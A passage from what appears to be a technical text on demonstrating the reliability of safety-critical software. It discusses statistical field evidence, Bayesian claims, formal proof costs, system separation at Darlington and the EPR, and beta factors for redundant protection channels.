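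The inputs may differ in the new plant. Ladkin's maintenance-mode example, given earlier, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a supplier's accurate log contains ten million demands without a failure, none of them with the combination of inputs that switches the program into maintenance mode. By the formula, this supports a PFD below 1 in 2 million at 99% confidence for the plants the log came from. But if the combination occurs on 1 demand in 1,000 in the customer's plant, the PFD there is at least 1 in 1,000.

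The trip's averaging program, which always responds too late to a compressor surge, has the same problem. At plant A, only 0.001% of demands are surges. A test of 46,000 demands drawn at random from plant A's has a 63% chance of containing no surges, in which case the program would pass. The program would be acceptable at plant A but not at plant B, where surges are far more common.

According to the chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, claiming less confidence does not make up for such a difference in inputs, because software has many points at which a slightly different input leads to completely different behaviour.

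Failures may also go unreported. If users report only one dangerous failure in ten, a log without failures has to be ten times as long to show the same thing, so the trip's target would take 460,000 demands instead of 46,000. Usually nobody knows the reporting rate. Some failures cause no harm and are easy to miss. If the trip fails to open the vent during a brief rise in pressure, the operators may never notice, but the failure still counts. Other failures are recorded as successes, as happened with the eroded O-rings on the shuttle. Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected, including those hidden by other failures.

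Software also changes while its field record accumulates. Daniels and Tudor point out that a log of 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten corrections is not equivalent to 10,000 failure-free hours, even if neither program has a known fault at the end. An assessor should ask how many of the claimed hours were run on the exact version offered, and on what hardware.

Some records don't fit the formula even when they are complete. Ladkin describes a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than the 46 million the formula requires. The formula assumes that earlier events don't affect the next hour. But an operating system stores information from start-up to shutdown, which can affect its later behavior, so each full run might count as a single independent trial. If runs last 1,000 hours, the client has 100,000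 trials rather than 100 million hours, and each trial is a long sequence of inputs that will probably never occur again. Ladkin considers a claim on this basis close to infeasible, although Annex D recommends its approach particularly for operating systems. A protection system that returns to the same initial state after every demand fits the assumption much better.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) is the official account. The rocket carried two identical inertial reference systems, which measured its movement and orientation, so that one could take over if the other failed.

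BTW Media summarises the sequence of events that the Board established. Both units contained an alignment function from Ariane 4 that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off, but engineers kept the old timing so that the two rockets had software in common. The function converted a value related to horizontal movement into a 16-bit number with a maximum of 32,767. On Ariane 5's trajectory, the value exceeded this limit. The program had no protection against the resulting error, and its specification required the processor to shut down. The two units failed about one data cycle apart.

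The spare could have helped if one unit had broken, but not with a number that was too large for both. A longer service record on Ariane 4 would not have revealed the fault either, because the software worked on the trajectories that Ariane 4 flew.

Engineers could have found the fault before launch, but the specification for the inertial system left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and the tests of the whole control system used simulated outputs instead of the real inertial units. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete tests with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible. It also recommends that no software function run in flight unless the rocket needs it.

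Whether the accident discredits the statistical method is disputed. In a 2013 mailing-list exchange, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Ladkin replies to the claim that Ariane 5 disproves it. He says the inputs on the two rockets did not overlap, so anyone applying the method to Ariane 5 would have broken one of its main conditions. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it is less reassuring for an assessor, who has to discover that the inputs differ before an accident happens.

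### Development methods and formal proof

Developers who cannot test for long enough often point to how carefully they worked. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose products have all met their targets so far. If we know nothing else, the probability that the next product will meet its target after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones and that somebody has shown that all ten met their targets.

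The standards recommend stricter methods for higher SILs, and it seems reasonable to expect better software from them, but it is unclear how much better. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagree about what failure rate they may claim for software developed with the recommended methods.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program or design has a stated property. For the trip, developers might prove that the program orders the vent to open within one second whenever three successive readings exceed the set point. The proof covers every possible sequence of readings, including ones a test is unlikely to contain. It does not show that the set point is low enough or that the sensor measures the pressure correctly.

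Proofs can also contain mistakes, whether people or software produce them. If a proof is wrong, we can't infer the program's failure rate from it, and the true rate could be very low or very high. It would be useful to know how often properties that developers had "proved" later turned out to be false, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting this statistic.

They suggest treating good practice and proof as evidence that a program has no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate, because developers use both to avoid faults or show that there are none. An assessor might reasonably say that a short, proved program has a 90% chance of having no faults. But these methods give no obvious reason to say that a faulty program fails once in 10,000 demands rather than once in 100.

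### Combining prior belief with tests

British nuclear regulators had to combine several kinds of evidence when they licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the case. The software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no worse than 1 in 10,000. Experts looked at the development process, the tests and the analysis of the code, but could not agree that these supported the figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim was possible for a simpler hardware system. The regulators accepted the weaker claim for the software on qualitative evidence, and extensive statistical testing supported it only after they had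 licensed the reactor.

Part of the reasoning at Sizewell B was that engineers who are fairly sure of a PFD of 1 in 10,000 can safely claim 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's PFD is below 0.0005 and can say nothing more. In the worst case, there is a 99% probability that the PFD is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% probability that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01, or about 0.0105, nearly all of it from the 1% of doubt. To safely claim 1 in 1,000 without any tests, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the PFD is below 1 in 10,000.

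Tests reduce this doubt quickly, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. After 50 failure-free demands, the worst-case figure falls from 0.0105 to 0.000573. It cannot fall below 0.0005, however long the test, unless the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults.

This method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only the beliefs that an expert is willing to state and takes the worst case for everything else. It can make a short test look very powerful. If the vessel's engineers were 99% confident that the trip's PFD is below 1 in 20,000, about 75 failure-free demands would bring the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand below 1 in 10,000. The classical calculation requires 46,000 failure-free demands, but it supports a different claim, 99% confidence that the PFD itself is below 1 in 10,000. Seventy-five demands can show that the trip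 isn't very unreliable but are too few to distinguish a PFD of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 20,000, so an assessor should spend most of the time examining the basis for the 99%.

### Autonomous vehicles

Developers of autonomous vehicles depend heavily on road testing, because much of the software learns from data and is difficult to verify in other ways. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how far a vehicle must drive to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. They put the human rate in the United States in 2013 at about one death per 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle matches that rate or does better, the classical formula requires 275 million miles without a death.

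With conservative Bayesian inference, the required distance depends on what the assessor believes beforehand. An assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

In odds, 90% confidence is 9 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. Starting from 10% confidence, it has to multiply them by 171. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would also complete 69 million miles without a death almost half the time, so most of the evidence for the vehicle in the first example has to come from before the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, which developers can verify without relying on machine learning.

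Deaths during the test make the required distances much longer. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion, given 43 deaths and the 90% starting belief.

Updates are another difficulty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that road tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and it calls for some driving with each new version. Zhao and colleagues estimate how much. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had direct reason to believe the old version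 was very safe, but has only a doubtful comparison for the new one.

The level of detail in the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to let a vehicle continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. In one example, it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring confidence requires roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the analysis ignores the type of mistake, but about 10 trillion if it distinguishes the types.

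If the assessor has weaker prior knowledge, no number of correct decisions is enough. The assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make this type of mistake, so a single such mistake may mean that the monitor is bad. Salako and Muhammad conclude that calculations meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic if the records lack detail.

They also examine what happens if successive decisions are related. A run without failures raises confidence at first, but past a certain length it starts to lower confidence. The run might reflect a long period of easy conditions, such as driving on the same dry motorway, which is weaker evidence than the same number of miles of mixed driving.

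### Does software have a failure rate?

Daniels and Tudor think engineers have applied a method for hardware to software, where it does not fit. Software does not corrode or wear out, and a program either handles an input correctly or does not. They favour the position of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which does not translate its development levels into failure rates. DO-178C says that existing methods of predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

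One of their examples is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Another program adds one to a counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that both examples break the method's conditions. The date is an input to the first program, and the test contained no leap day. In the second, each run depends on the runs before it. Engineers can avoid this dependence by resetting the program between runs, as in his example of a nuclear reactor shutdown device that clears its memory after each command. He agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should simply look up a number in Annex D.

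The formulas also justify a weaker claim than the leap-year example suggests. At 95% confidence, 35,040 failure-free hours support a mean time to failure of only about 16 months. By Littlewood and Strigini's result, the program has an even chance of failing in the next four years. Its failure the next day is unlikely on these figures but consistent with them. The calculation leaves out that every copy of the program in the world fails on the same day, which is a more serious problem for an owner of 200 vessels than the average failure rate.

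Daniels and Tudor are right that the conditions are hard to meet, and a large, changing program may never meet them. Their objection is much weaker for a small protection program that starts from the same state each time.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that even a rough estimate of software reliability is useful. In the paper's example, a system fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and B of 10⁻². Analysts often give software an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C seem to cause almost all the risk. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, A and B together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C, and the owner should improve them first. An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to avoid this mistake.

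Ashmore also shows that large tests have become practical. His test system ran 320 cases a second on each processor core and checked every answer against a formal specification. Within a day, 32 cores could try every input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million combinations. Testing every input avoids the statistical question, though the specification may still be wrong. Ashmore accepts that most software has far too many inputs for this, and he considers millions of hours of testing barely plausible for real-time software.

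Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in 2011 and still found that some systems have requirements stricter than anyone can show to be met before the system enters service. Some requirements had become even stricter. Sizewell B's protection system as a whole needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 10 million, while a newer reactor design proposed for Britain needed 1 in a billion. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment reproduces real use and detects every failure.

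They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no software can support a claim better than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the available money, and a few lines of code in a protection system have little in common with air traffic control. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim. They urged engineers to consider testing and proof while choosing a design, and to prefer designs for which they can collect better evidence.

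## Reducing the number of subsystems that must be proved safe

Littlewood and Strigini advise preferring designs for which engineers can collect better evidence. This advice is partly about structure, because the evidence needed grows faster than the number of parts that safety depends on.

### Why the testing grows with the square

If a single unit did the whole job of the vessel's trip, the formula for failure-free tests gives 46,000 demands to show, at 99% confidence, that it meets the trip's budget of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If five subsystems share the job (a sensor, a signal converter, a logic unit, a valve controller and the vent valve), each may use only a fifth of that budget, or 1 failure in 50,000 demands. Showing this takes 230,000 failure-free demands for each subsystem and 1.15 million for all five, 25 times the total for the single unit.

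In general, if the trip may have a PFD of P and n subsystems share it equally, each may have a PFD of P ÷ n. Each then needs about 4.6 × n ÷ P failure-free demands, and there are n of them:

total demands = n × (4.6 × n ÷ P) = 4.6 × n² ÷ P

| Subsystems | Permitted PFD of each | Demands for each | Demands in total | Time on one bench, at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 46,000 | 32 days |
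| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 92,000 | 184,000 | 128 days |
| 5 | 1 in 50,000 | 230,000 | 1.15 million | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 4.6 million | almost 9 years |

This assumes that engineers prove each subsystem separately, to its own share of the budget. Testing the whole chain end to end needs only 46,000 demands however many subsystems there are, because each demand exercises all of them. Engineers can also test each subsystem separately with 46,000 demands and judge the results together, provided the subsystems fail independently and each receives the inputs it would get in the chain.

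Both shortcuts support a claim about one particular chain, and only while that chain stays the same. If a supplier replaces the logic unit, the engineers have to test the chain again. With ten subsystems that each change once in five years, they would do this twice a year, and each test would occupy a bench for a month. A supplier who sells the same logic unit to 50 plants cannot rely on any one plant's chain, and has to prove the unit safe on its own. A safety argument with many suppliers and frequent changes therefore tends to need the more expensive options in the table.

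### Costs that testing does not show

Five subsystems have 10 possible pairs, and ten have 45. For each pair, someone has to work out what one subsystem does when the other malfunctions, such as whether the logic unit detects that the signal converter has frozen and keeps sending its last good reading. The National Research Council considers the number and strength of such dependencies a good indicator of how much work a safety argument will take.

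In software, the connections can far outnumber the parts that matter. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) describes a business application with three layers. Five functions in the top layer used three functions of interest in the database, but more than 80,000 functions in the middle layer could also call those three. Proving that nothing misused the three database functions would require accounting for all of these possible callers.

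The owner of a system has to re-examine the evidence that it is safe after every change, even if most of that evidence turns out to be reusable. The National Research Council regards a modified system as a new system, since a local change can affect parts that nobody touched. In many programming languages, even recompiling unchanged code can alter what it does.

Each added part of a safety function also needs specifications, test records and independent review that suit the function's SIL. The National Research Council's rule of thumb is that reviewing a safety argument should cost at most a tenth of what building the argument cost. That share is modest, but the reviewers are often a small regulator's only specialists, and a delay in their work can hold up an entire plant.

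### The Darlington shutdown systems

This happened at Darlington, a nuclear power station with four reactors east of Toronto. Each reactor has two shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Canadian regulations require designers to separate such systems completely from the plant's control system and, as far as possible, from each other. Darlington's were the first in Canada to rely on software to determine when to shut down a reactor.

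Wassyng and colleagues put the shutdown systems at 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code and the control system at more than 500,000. These counts are a crude measure and depend on what one includes. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, give about 26,000 lines for the original versions of both shutdown systems. The breakdown they received for the first system totaled some 22,000 lines, of which only about 2,500 were executable and the rest were comments. Still, the control system is more than ten times as long as the shutdown systems, and a different method of counting is unlikely to close that gap.

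The shutdown software is smaller because its job is simpler. It compares measurements such as neutron levels, pressure, temperature and coolant flow with fixed limits, and shuts the reactor down if any measurement is outside its limit. According to Lawford and Wassyng, the first shutdown system has 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Once a shutdown starts it has to run to completion, so the program needs no logic for cancelling it. The control system has to continuously keep a changing chain reaction stable and inside the safe limits while producing as much power as possible, and each of its actions affects what it has to do next.

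Wassyng and colleagues explain the benefit with a conjecture they call "conservation of complexity", which holds that every problem has some inherent complexity and that no program that solves the whole problem can be simpler than that. Dividing a program into modules makes each module simpler but moves the complexity into the connections between them. Separating shutdown from control avoids this because the two have almost no connections. Together they are as complex as before, but shutdown, which needs the strongest evidence, contains only a small share of the complexity.

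The conjecture is hard to test because, as its proponents admit, there is no accepted measure of a problem's complexity. It is still a useful reminder to check where the complexity has gone. At Darlington, some of it moved into the physics calculations that determine the shutdown program's limits. The program's checks against those limits are simple, but even a perfect program would fail if a limit were wrong. The calculations are not simple, and whether the software behind them is correct is still a subject of research.

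Even the small part took a lot of work to prove safe. The utility, Ontario Hydro, and the reactor's developer wrote and tested the software before agreeing with the regulator on what would count as evidence. By 1987 the regulator doubted that anyone could review the code properly, and it hired the computer scientist David Parnas. He recommended a rewrite, but the utility refused because it trusted the existing code and feared new mistakes. In 1989 they agreed to review the code using mathematical tables. One team wrote the requirements as tables, a second worked out from the code what each routine did and wrote that as tables, and a third compared the two sets by hand.

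Craigen and colleagues report that the review took about 35 person-years. At times 25 to 30 people worked on it, and a contractor hired for six weeks stayed for almost ten months. The paperwork for each shutdown system filled 25 thick binders. The shutdown computers cost about 16 million Canadian dollars in all, a quarter of it for verification, although the utility had expected software to save it one million. The delay cost at least another 40 million and possibly 240 million, because the licence came at least two or three months late, perhaps as much as a year, and interest on the idle plant was 20 million dollars a month.

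Some of this effort was needed because the teams were going first. They had to invent the method as they went along, with almost no software to help them. But even if effort grew only in proportion to the amount of code, reviewing the control system in the same way would have taken more than 600 person-years, and Wassyng and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow much faster than the code.

People involved disagree about what the review found. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that it uncovered a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. The utility's engineers said nobody had found a safety-related problem. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the teams did change the code in a few places where safety was at issue. The reviewers also persuaded the developers to remove the program's self-checking code. Parnas considered these checks meaningless,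 and they had made a program meant to be simple harder to review.

The regulator allowed full power in February 1990, on conditions described in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011). The utility could not change the software, because any change might have meant repeating the whole review, and it had to produce a new design within a few years. The engineers built the second version to be easy to prove again after a change. They listed the changes they expected and confined each to one module. They also proved the program for ranges of constants instead of single values, so that someone could later adjust a limit within its range without a new proof.

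### From the list of hazards to a small part

An engineer who wants a similar separation for the pressure vessel starts with the hazards, excess pressure and a corroded wall, and traces which parts could cause each one and which could fail to stop it. Suppose the plant's designers have put the trip's logic into the control computer, which also stores recipes, prints reports and lets the supplier log in from outside. A mistake in the report program could then fill the memory or occupy the processor just as the pressure rises. Because the report program can disable the trip, it is safety-relevant, and so is everything else on that computer.

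The engineer then moves the trip's logic to a small unit with its own pressure sensor and its own connection to the vent valve. This unit opens the valve when the pressure exceeds the set point. It has no recipes, reports or remote access. Finally, the engineer has to show that nothing outside the unit can stop it from opening the valve, because otherwise the smaller count of safety-relevant subsystems is not valid.

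*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) makes the general case for such designs. If a critical property depends on code all over a system, someone has to examine all of it, and in effect all of it becomes critical. If one component can guarantee the property, the rest can be ordinary software. The cost of assurance should then depend on how extensive and complicated the critical properties are, and much less on the size of the system. Jackson's example is an online shop that keeps billing strictly separate from product search, so that a mistake in the search code cannot cause a customer to be charged the wrong amount.

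Jackson advises starting from properties, such as "the vent opens before the pressure exceeds what the steel can withstand", rather than from functions, such as "the trip function". A list of functions can miss a danger that comes from somewhere else. He criticises the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme, for examining only the security functions, when many attacks succeed through functions that nobody thought were related to security. He also suggests asking which properties are not critical, since a team that cannot name any has probably not yet worked out which ones are.

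The National Research Council divides the resulting argument into three parts. For the vessel, the engineer must show that opening the vent at the set point keeps the pressure down, that this depends only on the trip unit, and that the trip unit works. Teams usually put most of their effort into the third part. The second, which the Council calls the independence argument, allows them to ignore everything else in the plant, so a gap there is worse than a gap in the tests of the unit.

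### Separate boxes, partitions and kernels

Independence is easiest to show when the safety part has its own hardware. A program on one computer can affect a program on another only through a cable or through the plant, and an inspector can follow the cables. Wassyng and colleagues would like to see separate safety hardware in radiotherapy. A doctor would enter the largest permitted dose for a patient into a simple device, which would measure the radiation and stop the beam at that dose, whatever the treatment machine's software was doing.

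Weight, cost and space often rule out separate computers, particularly in vehicles. Wassyng and colleagues note that safety functions in cars, such as automatic braking, may share processors and data connections with other subsystems. Designers can partition a shared computer by giving each program a fixed region of memory and fixed slices of processor time. The safety program still depends on the hardware and on the software that enforces the partitions, so both need safety evidence as strong as the program's own.

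The choice of programming language affects how hard this evidence is to produce. In C, a program can treat almost any number as a memory address and write to it. The National Research Council points out that when programs written in such a language share memory, nobody can argue from the design alone that they leave each other's data untouched. Unless developers restrict themselves to a safer subset of the language and check that they have kept to it, every program in that memory counts as safety-relevant.

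A safety kernel is a small program that all dangerous commands have to pass through. In the vessel's plant, a kernel could pass the control system's commands to the inlet valve but block any that would open it further while the pressure was above a limit. The control software then could not open the valve further at high pressure, however many mistakes it contained. This works only if the software has no other route to the valve.

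*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2021) explains the distinction computer scientists draw between requirements that something bad never happens and requirements that something good eventually does. A program that does nothing satisfies every requirement of the first kind, and a kernel that can only refuse commands is in a similar position. It can keep the inlet from opening, but it cannot open the vent if the gas is already heating up, so such a kernel suits hazards for which doing nothing is safe.

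Operating systems also have kernels, which control memory and communication for all other programs, so a partitioned computer depends on them. Wassyng and colleagues mention two microkernels (small kernels) with strong evidence behind them: QNX, which is certified to SIL 3, and seL4, which its developers verified by mathematical proof.

### What a proof costs

The seL4 proof is the best-known measure of how much work such a proof takes. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues, who published it in 2009, reported that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which roughly 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into reusable tools and methods. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, more than 20 for each line of C.

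seL4's proof took about half a working day per line of C, while Darlington's review by hand took about a third of a day per line. At seL4's rate, a control system of 500,000 lines would take more than a thousand person-years, so for a long time only very small programs were candidates for full proof. The vessel's trip might need a safety program of a few hundred lines, which would take less than a year of work even at that rate.

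In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became able to write long proofs that a small program can check step by step, so an assessor does not have to trust the AI system. This ought to reduce the time specialists spend writing proofs, which was seL4's largest cost, and it makes proof realistic for larger parts than before. The saving on a complete safety argument is smaller and harder to estimate. A supplier who quotes a low price for a machine-written proof should be able to say how many hours people spent stating what to prove, checking the assumptions and dealing with the failures that the attempt revealed.

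Stating what to prove remains difficult. Lampson observes that people who translate an English description into mathematics usually discover that they have overlooked many details. An AI system can help find these gaps and can draft the specification, but somebody who knows the plant still has to judge whether the draft describes what the plant needs. A proof checker cannot judge this, and if the assumptions contradict one another, it will accept a proof of any claim.

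Software can meet its specification and still contribute to an accident if the specification is wrong. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software blocked reverse thrust until signals from the landing gear indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft slid on a film of water on the runway, and the signals did not come. The National Research Council reports that nine seconds passed before reverse thrust became available, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment. A proof of the code would have confirmed that the software met its specification.

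The mathematics can also contain hidden assumptions. Jackson gives the example of binary search, a standard method for searching a sorted list, which programmers had used for years, relying on a published proof. The proof assumed that adding two positions in the list never gives a number too large for the computer to hold. That was reasonable when memories were small, but lists later grew long enough to make it false. The original seL4 proof likewise assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Such assumptions may be acceptable, but each concerns a part of the system that still needs other evidence.

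The value of making proofs easier depends on how often faulty code causes accidents. In an analysis cited by Jackson, coding errors caused only 3% of fatal accidents attributed to software. Mistakes in requirements and in how people used the systems were far more common. The share caused by coding errors may be low partly because developers of critical software already check their code with great care. Easier proofs could reduce the work needed to keep it low, but they would do little to prevent the other 97% of these accidents.

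### How a reduction goes wrong

The vessel's trip now has its own small unit. Suppose a manager then saves money by removing the trip's pressure sensor and sending it the control system's reading over the plant network. If that reading freezes and the control system loses control as a result, the trip receives the same frozen reading and does nothing, even though the drawing still shows the two systems as separate boxes.

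A shared network can also spread the effects of a trivial mistake. In 1997 an officer calibrating a fuel valve on the American warship USS Yorktown entered a zero into a database program and, according to Jackson, the ship's entire control and navigation network went down. The Navy blamed human error and trained its crews to avoid entering zeros, but it left the database connected to the ship's propulsion.

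Shared services are easier to miss than shared data. MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), a joint document of nuclear regulators from several countries, describes less important systems that could overload the electrical supply of more important ones, or that controlled the ventilation cooling their equipment. If a separate trip unit sits in a cabinet that overheats when the control system switches off the fan, the unit is not independent of the control system.

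A control system can also invalidate the argument without interfering with the trip. If a new control program runs the vessel closer to its limit to increase output, the trip has to act more often. The evidence for the trip is still valid, but the vessel ruptures more often, in proportion to the extra demands. The National Research Council gives a similar example, in which a protection system that was supposed to act at most ten times a year acts far more often. It recommends taking such a system out of service, or protecting it in some other way, until someone has re-examined the argument. Separation allows weaker evidence for the control system, but someone still has to measure how often it makes demands on the trip.

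The easiest way to reduce the number of safety-relevant parts is to relabel them. A team may classify a display as "information only" although operators make safety decisions from it. This can also happen unintentionally, and the National Research Council describes how pilots may come to depend on a moving map that its designers did not consider critical to flight. Parts can also contain software that the buyer did not count. MDEP mentions small digital devices inside circuit breakers, diesel generators and cooling systems, for which regulators had few rules when the first EPR projects began.

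A simple check on any such label is to ask what happens if the part does the worst thing it physically can at the worst time. If the result includes the hazard or a failed trip, the part belongs on the list, whatever the documents call it.

### The dispute over the EPR

The EPR, a large pressurised water reactor developed by the French company Areva, had several of these problems. In April 2009 the British regulator, HSE, sent Areva and the utility EDF a formal letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009). It described the reactor's control and protection systems as "overly complex" and warned that this could prevent approval of the design.

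HSE was concerned that less important systems in the EPR could send signals to the protection system, including permissions that affected what it did. British practice allows a safety system to send data to less important systems but not to receive any from them, so that their faults cannot spread to it. HSE also objected that the main protection system and one of the reactor's control systems used the same computer platform, so a single fault in the platform might disable both.

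HSE also thought the reliability figures claimed for the EPR would be very difficult, if not impossible, to support. Areva and EDF claimed a PFD of 1 in 100,000 for the computerised protection system, ten times better than the limit nuclear standards normally accept for such systems. They claimed 1 in 10,000 for the computerised backup, which is the limit for equipment of the highest safety class, although the backup belonged to a lower class. The two figures multiply to 1 in a billion, a hundred times better than the figure for Sizewell B, where the second system used simpler hardware. HSE thought more credible figures would push the estimated risk close to or beyond its limits.

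HSE also disagreed with how some systems were classified. Of the eight it listed, it agreed with the proposed class of only two and thought the others were probably one class too low. For example, the designers had put the operators' main control screens in a low class because a better-qualified panel could take over if they failed. HSE replied that equipment in normal use should itself meet the standard for the job it does.

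On 2 November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators wrote in a rare joint statement, ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), that a safety system that protects against the failure of a control system should not fail together with it. The EPR's original design did not comply with this principle, because there was "a very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between the control and safety systems. Areva and the utilities agreed to change the design.

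Areva answered that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety, as World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* reported. That fairly describes what the regulators had written but understates the problem. The regulators objected that the connections made it impossible to accept the argument that the EPR was safe, though they had not shown that it was unsafe. Changes were harder to make because builders in Finland and France were already far along with their plants.

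HSE soon found that the dispute was no reason to stop the British review from moving to its next stage, and by 2020 MDEP had reported that designers had modified parts of the system. The regulators also reported finding no significant problems in the protection system's computer platform. The safety argument had failed because of the connections between components, even though the components themselves were good.

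### Fewer parts without single points of failure

Engineers may reasonably object that reducing the number of safety-relevant parts makes everything depend on one part. Standards in several industries have a rule against this, usually that no single failure may stop a safety function from working. Aviation has a related rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. A trip with one sensor, one logic unit and one valve breaks such a rule, however small and well proved each of them is.

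Reducing the number of safety-relevant subsystems conflicts less with the rule against single failures than it seems to. The effort of proving a system safe depends mainly on how many different designs the engineers have to understand and how many parts must all work at the same time. The rule requires spare copies, which add no new designs and mean that not every part has to work. Designers can therefore make the safety function small first and then duplicate it.

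The Darlington nuclear plant combined redundancy with a small program in its shutdown systems. Each system has three channels and acts when two of them call for a shutdown. If one channel fails silently, the other two can still shut the reactor down, and a false alarm in one channel cannot stop the reactor by itself. All three channels run the same program, so the reviewers had to examine it only once. Tripling a control system of 500,000 lines would have protected against broken hardware in the same way, but nobody could have shown that its program was right.

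All three copies contain the same design mistakes, which is one reason to give a reactor a second shutdown system that works differently. The copies also need testing and calibration, and people make mistakes doing this. MDEP reports that, in the regulators' experience, common-cause faults in safety systems come mainly from incorrect maintenance or calibration, not from design. The regulators welcome backup systems only where these do not make the whole too complicated to maintain, and they warn against assuming that another system always adds safety. HSE took a similar position on the EPR, calling the design too complex but also asking Areva and EDF to consider adding a backup built from simple hardware.

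The outputs of duplicated channels also have to be combined somewhere, and a fault at that point can defeat all the channels. In Darlington's first shutdown system, relays outside the three computers combine their votes. Relays can stick, but they contain no software, and an engineer can work out on paper every way they might fail.

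## How much a second or third channel can be claimed to add

Suppose the best trip the vessel's owner can buy fails on 1 demand in 1,000, ten times as often as the requirement allows. The supplier suggests fitting two, each with its own sensor, logic unit and vent valve, so that either can release the gas. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The vessel would then rupture once in 10 million years, a hundredth as often as the requirement allows.

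Showing with 99% confidence that a system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 1 in 1,000 takes 4,600 failure-free demands, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes 4.6 million. Multiplying the PFDs of two 1-in-1,000 channels gives 1 in a million without the extra tests, but it assumes that the channels fail independently, and somebody has to justify that assumption.

### The beta factor

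Engineers often allow for shared causes with a beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that hit every channel at once. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) treats it as a conditional probability: if a failure occurs in one channel, it is the chance that the same failure occurs in all the other working channels at that moment. For two channels that each have a PFD of p, and a beta factor of β:

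PFD of the pair ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to overlap. For the vessel, with p = 0.001 and 0.1 demands a year, the formula gives these results:

| Beta factor | PFD of the pair | One rupture in about |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | 10 million years |
| 1% | 0.000011 | 910,000 years |
| 5% | 0.000051 | 200,000 years |
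| 10% | 0.000101 | 99,000 years |
| 20% | 0.000201 | 50,000 years |

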